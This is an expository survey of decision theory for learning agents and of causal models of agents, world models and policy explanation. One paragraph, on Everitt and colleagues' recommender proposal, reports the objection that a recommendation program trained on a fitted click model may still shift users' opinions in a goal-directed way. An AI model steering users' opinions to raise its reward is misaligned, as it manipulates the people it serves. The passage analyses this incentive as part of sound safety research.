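Their first theorem covers learners that come to choose the action with the highest estimated value and whose estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, the limit is strongly ratifiable. If another action were better under the limiting policy, the learner's estimates would eventually rank that action higher, and the learner would move away from that policy. Common algorithms, including Q-learning, meet the accuracy condition if the environment changes continuously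 with the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and its learning rates are suitable.

If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong, and only the weaker condition that the actions it still takes have equal values applies. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including the one that always takes one box. A learner could therefore keep the $1,000,000 by never finding out that the second box would add $1,000. Avoiding exploration in this way doesn't work in general, because in some problems the best policy mixes actions of unequal value.

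#### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous Newcomblike process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death chooses between them with the same probabilities as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that occasionally explores but otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy cannot converge.

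Softmax learners, which give higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, can mix actions. In a version where one city is less dangerous, Bell and colleagues found that these learners reliably reached the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the researchers constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and learning moves the policy away from this mix whenever it gets close. They proved that, under conditions some softmax learners meet, the policy has zero probability of converging to it.

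Even the long-run frequencies of actions may not converge. Bell and colleagues conjecture that learners never converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −10, and the opponent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the learner. In their simulations, learners kept switching actions and stayed with each one for longer and longer.

They prove that if a learner becomes nearly deterministic, any actions it takes with positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when each is the fixed policy. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and always two-boxing earns $1,000, so the frequencies cannot settle on a mix of the two.

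However, they can keep taking one box almost all the time even if the policy never converges. The learner with the pooled estimates of $820,000 and $181,000 has played 1,000 rounds with each version of its policy. Suppose it averages all its past rewards for each option, and from now on takes the option with the higher average but explores the other 1% of the time. It will mostly take one box for about 80 million rounds, until exploration has raised the average for two boxes above the average for one. When it then switches to two boxes, the predictor switches too, and a single poor result is usually enough to bring the average for two boxes back below the average for one. In the long run, about one in a thousand of its two-box choices comes from such a switch and the rest from exploration, so it still takes one box about 99% of the time. A learner that starts by taking both boxes keeps doing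 so, except when exploring, because the opaque box is almost always empty when it tries taking only one.

#### Learning the value of a policy

The obvious remedy is to estimate the values of policies instead of actions. A learner that tried p = 0 and p = 1 for a thousand rounds each would average $1,000 per round with the first and $1,000,000 with the second. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies usually finds that they converge to the best policy among those considered. But there are far more policies than actions, so a practical method has to predict the values of untried policies from those it has tried. Bell and colleagues cite recent work on learning such predictions but consider it unclear how practical the approach is.

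*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up their argument for evaluating policies more directly. The agent it describes allows for none of its models being exactly right, and plans using a lower bound on expected reward instead of a single estimate. The implementation covers bandits and Newcomb-like problems with no changing state, so it does not address longer sequences of decisions. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, proposes a broader kind of test, in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

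### Sequences of acts

An evidential agent that makes several decisions has to choose how much of its future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define two versions. An action-evidential agent conditions on its next act, while a policy-evidential agent conditions on everything it would do from now on, including in situations that may never arise.

They illustrate the difference by adding a doctor to the toxoplasmosis problem. Before it knows whether it will meet a kitten, the agent can pay the doctor to detect and remove the parasite. A policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count that evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

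Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act. Everitt and colleagues prove this for a causal graph in which the agent's policy does not influence the hidden state. In the Newcomb calculation, an independent predictor consults the policy, which adds that influence. Replacing the policy therefore also changes what is in the box, so the effect of a policy differed from the effect of an act.

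In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can influence the prediction only by acting before it. The agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Once it has signed, taking one box is better by $1,000. If the agent can sign before the prediction, it signs, takes one box and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. Evidential agents don't need the contract because they take one box anyway.

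Evidential agents have trouble with a different variant, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it has seen the contents, its act gives no further information about them, so it will take both boxes. It therefore refuses to look, even if looking carries no penalty. As in the tickle defence, the observation would make the two theories agree, but here the agent avoids it.

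Causal decision theory also has a problem, because an agent's choices can depend on how the modeller represents uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues show that one can remove the hidden state from a model and treat all its effects as randomness in the environment, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. Evidential agents choose as before, but a causal agent now makes the same choices as an action-evidential one. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for this. They conclude that neither theory is a complete answer for agents that are part of the world they act in.

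### Acts the agent knows it will not take

Self-knowledge makes the two theories agree, but if an agent is certain which act it will take, the conditional values of its other acts are undefined. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain, perhaps from studying its own program, that it will take the $5. Its probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

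Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss a version of this five-and-ten problem that uses logic instead of probability. The agent looks for proofs of what would follow from each act and picks the act with the better provable result. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that proved this statement early would take the $5 because of it, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that the agent can find such a proof.

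Exploration solves the simple case, because an agent that takes the $10 once in a thousand rounds sees that it gets $10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* avoids the need for actual exploration by considering policies that give every act a positive probability, then letting the probabilities of the unwanted acts shrink to zero. Taking the $10 is worth $10 throughout, and therefore also in the limit, so an evidential agent takes it.

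In Newcomb's problem, as the probability p of taking one box approaches 1, the conditional value of taking both boxes depends on whether the predictor can foresee that unlikely choice. With the independent predictor, which can't, the value approaches $1,001,000. With the predictor that reads the seed, it is $1,000 for every p below 1. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 per round from either predictor, so it can't learn from its own results which value is right.

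## Modelling an agent from outside as part of a causal system

An engineer who studies an agent from outside has to either leave its actions out of her model, treating them as settings that somebody picks, or include them as events with causes of their own.

### Actions as indices and actions as variables

Control theory usually leaves the choice of action outside the model. For example, a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without rewards, gives the probability P_ss′(a) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. The action selects which table of transition probabilities applies, and the model assigns no probability to the action itself.

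These tables are enough for planning, because they predict the results of any policy that responds to the state. But they can't show how likely the agent is to choose an action, or what we can infer about hidden facts from its choice. For example, an index model gives a hockey player close to the goal a 1/4 chance of scoring with a shot. It can't express the 1/2 chance of scoring for shots that players chose to take, because that chance depends on why they chose to shoot.

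If the action is a variable in a causal graph, it has parents and a probability given those parents. The model defines both P(Y | A=a) and P(Y | do(A=a)), which can differ. Using the truncation rule to set the action to each of its values converts this model into an index model. The reverse conversion requires knowing how the agent chooses its action.

People write P(s′ | s, a) for both the conditional and the causal probability, so the notation doesn't show the difference. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, mention a standard device that makes it explicit. The modeller gives the action an extra parent, a switch that is either off or set to a particular action. While the switch is off, the agent's usual reasons determine the action. Seeing action a means conditioning on A=a with the switch off, and doing a means conditioning on the switch being set to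 a.

### Reading a controller's log

Suppose a program controls the heater in a greenhouse. Half of all nights are cold, and the temperature depends on the weather and the heater:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 15 °C | 5 °C |
| Mild night | 25 °C | 15 °C |

The program receives an accurate forecast and turns the heater on when the night will be cold. Turning the heater on raises the temperature by 10 °C on any night. An engineer has a log of the heater and the temperature, but not of the forecasts. The logged temperature is 15 °C every night, with or without heating, so the heater appears to have no effect.

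As with the hockey shots, a little exploration hardly helps an observer who can't see what the agent acted on. If the program decides by coin toss on a tenth of nights, the difference in the log is only 1 °C, but the program can get the correct 10 °C by keeping separate averages for each forecast.

By the lemma on action-sufficient sets, the program's estimates are causal because it conditions on the forecast. This guarantee doesn't extend to the engineer, because she is working offline from a log of the program's decisions. She needs the forecasts as well as the log, and she needs the program to have explored, because without exploration the heater is never off on a cold night.

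### Changing the action, the observation or the policy

If the engineer doesn't know what the program responds to, she can experiment. She could keep the heater on, feed the program a false forecast, or replace its rule:

| Intervention | Cold nights | Mild nights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| Action: keep the heater on | 15 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |
| Observation: always forecast cold | 15 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |
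| Policy: heat only on mild nights | 5 °C | 25 °C | 15 °C |

Keeping the heater on shows what the heater does but not how the program decides. Giving the program a false forecast shows how it uses its input, because the program still makes the decision. The two interventions give the same temperatures here because the forecast affects the greenhouse only through the heater. The temperatures would differ if a gardener read the same forecast and closed the vents.

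Replacing the policy changes the response to the forecasts but leaves the forecasts accurate. Fixing the heater at any one setting would not have the same effect, because the new policy still treats cold and mild nights differently. The change also doesn't show up in the average temperature, which stays at 15 °C while the plants freeze on cold nights and overheat on mild ones.

These predictions assume that the program doesn't change its rule in response to the experiment. That is reasonable for one night, but a program that keeps learning might stop using the forecast after a month of false ones. To represent this change, the model needs a variable for the rule.

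### Mechanism variables

An influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities that agents try to increase. The arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. The diagram does not specify the agent's policy, and adding one turns it into an ordinary causal model.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every variable in such a graph a mechanism variable, which describes how the original variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the greenhouse temperature is the physics of the heater and the weather, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Mechanisms can also affect one another. An arrow from the heater's mechanism to the policy means the policy would be different if the heater worked differently.

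An agent can't observe the reward mechanism directly, but the mechanism can still affect its policy through learning. Kenton and colleagues derive the arrow between them from a two-round bandit problem. The reward mechanism affects the first round's reward, which affects the policy in the second round. Dropping the first round's action and reward from the graph and merging the two rounds leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

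In a repeated task, a change to a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the agent can learn about it and adapt its policy. A change to an ordinary variable, however, happens in one round after learning has settled, too late for the policy to respond.

### A definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues use these arrows to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

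0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. Compare this mouse with a clockwork one that always heads right:

| p | q | Cheese if it heads right | Cheese if it heads left | Living mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
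| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |

A million runs under the original setting would not distinguish the two mice, because both always head right. Changing the ice and the cheese together, as in the last row, would not distinguish them either. The experimenter has to change only the ice or only the cheese, and give the mouse time to learn about the change.

Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

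To test what the mouse wants, the experimenter can also hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice if it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese, but continues to respond if it liked the right-hand square for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels the decisions and utilities in a graph. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change and that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule.

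#### Frozen policies

If someone replaces the greenhouse heater with a cooler, the program will still switch the cooler on during cold nights. The program is therefore not an agent by this definition, but the program together with its designer is, because the designer would have written a different program for a cooler. Similarly, most trained reinforcement learning policies don't adapt once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

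This affects how far the engineer can trust predictions from a log. Schölkopf and colleagues expect a change to one mechanism to leave the others unchanged, but according to Kenton and colleagues, an agent's decision rule can change in response. If the engineer installs a heater twice as strong and retrains the program, the old log is no longer a reliable guide to when the heater will be on, even if it includes every forecast.

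The added variables can also expose a mistake in a safety argument. Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed in 2021 that a recommendation program should be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. According to their influence diagram, the program would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that engineers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the fitted model would change, and so would the policy trained on it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the program may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

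#### Objections to the definition

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose someone designs a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer itself becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if she leaves out correctness. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable for its purpose. They are less satisfied with how their algorithm handles a human and a robot that share a utility, which it wrongly labels as a single agent.

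*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises three further objections. The algorithm may find an agent when the modeller draws mechanism variables and none when she represents essentially the same system without them. It assumes that some of the variables represent utilities. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, although the philosophical view behind the definition treats agency as a matter of degree. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.

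The first objection is the most serious for an engineer. Suppose the greenhouse program has a sensor that detects whether the device heats or cools, and it switches the device on only when that would help. If the engineer draws the device's type as a mechanism, the program adapts to it and counts as an agent. If she draws it as another observation, the program follows a fixed rule and doesn't count as one. The experiments are the same in both cases, so the word "agent" adds nothing to a list of the changes the program responds to.

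### What the effects of one's own actions leave out

An agent can know exactly what its actions do and still not know how the rest of its environment works. Suppose a sailor decides each morning whether to sail. She scores 1 if she sails on a calm day or stays in port on a stormy one, and 0 otherwise. One day in five is stormy. Her barometer reads low on 80% of stormy days and 5% of calm ones, so in 100 days it reads low on 20, 16 of them stormy.

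From experience she learns that after a low reading, staying in port is worth 0.8 and sailing is worth 0.2. These values are causal because she bases her choice only on the reading. But she would have learned the same values if low readings caused storms.

Suppose someone now sets the barometer to low by hand and tells her so. If the weather causes the barometer reading, the chance of a storm is still 0.2 and she should sail. If the barometer reading causes the weather, the chance is 0.8 and she should stay in port. She can't use her action values to decide, because they don't depend on the direction of the arrow between the barometer and the storm.

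### Agents that adapt to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt prove a converse. If the sailor responds well to every such change, her responses contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph. Their theorem relies on four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility, but not the environment variables that the utility depends on. The sailor can't change the weather.
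- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single choice is always right.
- The variables in the model include all common causes, though the agent need not see them all.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and responds well to a large set of changes. The set includes fixing any environment variable or altering it by a rule that depends only on its own value, as well as random mixtures of such changes.

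If the agent's policy is optimal after every change, its policies determine, for almost all such tasks, the graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies after a change.

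#### Finding the point where the agent switches

The proof uses mixtures of changes to find out what the agent must know. Suppose a prankster always sets the sailor's barometer to low. With probability q he leaves the weather alone, and with probability 1 − q he also conjures up a storm. The sailor knows q but not which he has done. The chance of a storm is

0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q,

so she stays in port if q is below 0.625 and sails if it is above.

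An observer knows what the sailor wants but nothing about the weather. He sees her switch at q = 0.625 and infers that the chance of a storm at that value is 1/2. If x is the chance of a storm when someone only sets the barometer to low, then 0.625x + 0.375 = 0.5, so x = 0.2. He repeats the experiment with the barometer set to high and again gets 0.2, so he concludes that the barometer doesn't affect storms.

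The general proof first derives the probabilities of the variables that directly affect the utility from such switching points, then moves back to their causes. Variables that matter only because the agent observes them, like the barometer, need a separate step in which all but one of the agent's observations are hidden.

#### Objections to the theorem

The words "almost all" exclude some finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average, an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore it, so observing the agent's behaviour gives no information about that variable.

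The first assumption is more restrictive because it excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since they used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here refers to the case that the 2024 theorem left out.

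The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. In a footnote to a later paper, Richens and other co-authors remark that assuming this competence amounts to assuming a causal model from the start. This limits what we can conclude about real systems, which people test on only a few kinds of change, though it doesn't invalidate the proof. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

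Finally, the theorem uses "learning a causal model" in a weak sense. It shows that the sailor's list of responses to possible pranks carries the same information as a causal model, but not that she uses one to decide. She might have memorised each response without ever thinking about causes.

### Agents that can reach many goals

The later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), varies the goal instead of the environment. The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

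Anyone who can query this agent's policy with different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For δ = 0.1, n = 101 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy gives the same bound at n = 901, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may encode almost nothing about how likely the event is.

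The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must press a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. An optimal agent presses blue for every k up to 29 and red from 30 onwards, so an observer who sees only which button it presses can estimate the probability as 30/100. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but a longer sequence of pulls makes the estimate more precise.

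The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next state even if its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to achieve a goal, not how likely each action is to achieve it.

They also tested a simplified version of their algorithm on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

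#### What the recovered model contains

The recovered model treats actions as indices. Richens and colleagues write its probabilities as conditional, which causes no error here because the agent observes the whole state. The theorem therefore shows that a competent agent's policy encodes the effects of its actions. An online learner can also estimate these effects when the conditional and causal probabilities agree.

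The sailor had this knowledge too, but she couldn't tell from it whether the barometer drives the weather. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that almost any transition function is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between two variables in the same state, yet knowing the transition function is enough for planning towards any goal. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

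#### Does the policy really contain a model?

Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. They argue that a general agent has to learn a world model, which removes a main reason for trying to build such an agent without one. But Brooks could accept the theorem and point out that it concerns information an observer can extract from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues concede that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

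The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. One argument for the stronger reading is that the extraction algorithm takes only the policy as input and works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, so the information about a particular environment must come from the policy. An argument against it is that the observer has to ask many questions about artificial goals and do the arithmetic himself.

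The extraction can also miss knowledge. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly may fail the competence condition, and researchers might then learn more by examining its internal activations.

The 2025 proof covers only fully observed environments and leaves open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that question. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also derives what an agent must know from how well it performs.

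### Explaining a trained policy

A researcher who wants to know why a trained policy succeeds or fails has the same problem as the greenhouse engineer, because the policy's actions depend on what it observes. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out. The shifts don't depend on anything the policy observed, so any association between them and the total reward is causal. The policy still reacts to what happens after a shift, so the measured effect of an early shift includes the policy's later corrections.

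An episode can contain hundreds of actions, and a list of hundreds of effects would explain little. Kekić and colleagues therefore look for a single summary variable through which the shifts affect the reward. Suppose an episode has two actions. Increasing the first by 1 adds 3 to the total reward, and increasing the second by 1 subtracts 1. For shifts δ₁ and δ₂, the summary of the intervention is 3δ₁ − δ₂. This explains that the policy would get a higher reward with a larger first action and a smaller second one.

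The method also handles nonlinear relationships. It learns one function that summarises the states and actions of an episode, and another that summarises the shifts. It adjusts both functions so that the simple model responds to the summarised shifts much as the full system responds to the real ones.

Kekić and colleagues prove that the explanation is unique, apart from changes of scale and offset, if the simple model matches the full system exactly, the noise is additive and meets a technical condition, and the summary variable affects the reward. Without such a guarantee, a flexible method might find conflicting explanations for the same data. Kekić and colleagues also prove that exact matches exist for one family of systems, but they don't expect that family to cover every case. Explanations learned from data are approximate, so the uniqueness proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

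Kekić and colleagues report that the method uncovered biases and failure modes in trained policies in tests on pendulum control and robot table tennis. Because the shifts are small, these explanations describe what happens near the policy's current behaviour and could miss a very different stroke that works better. They also describe a policy that has stopped learning. To find out whether the robot would learn a different stroke with a heavier ball, a researcher would have to change the ball and retrain the robot.
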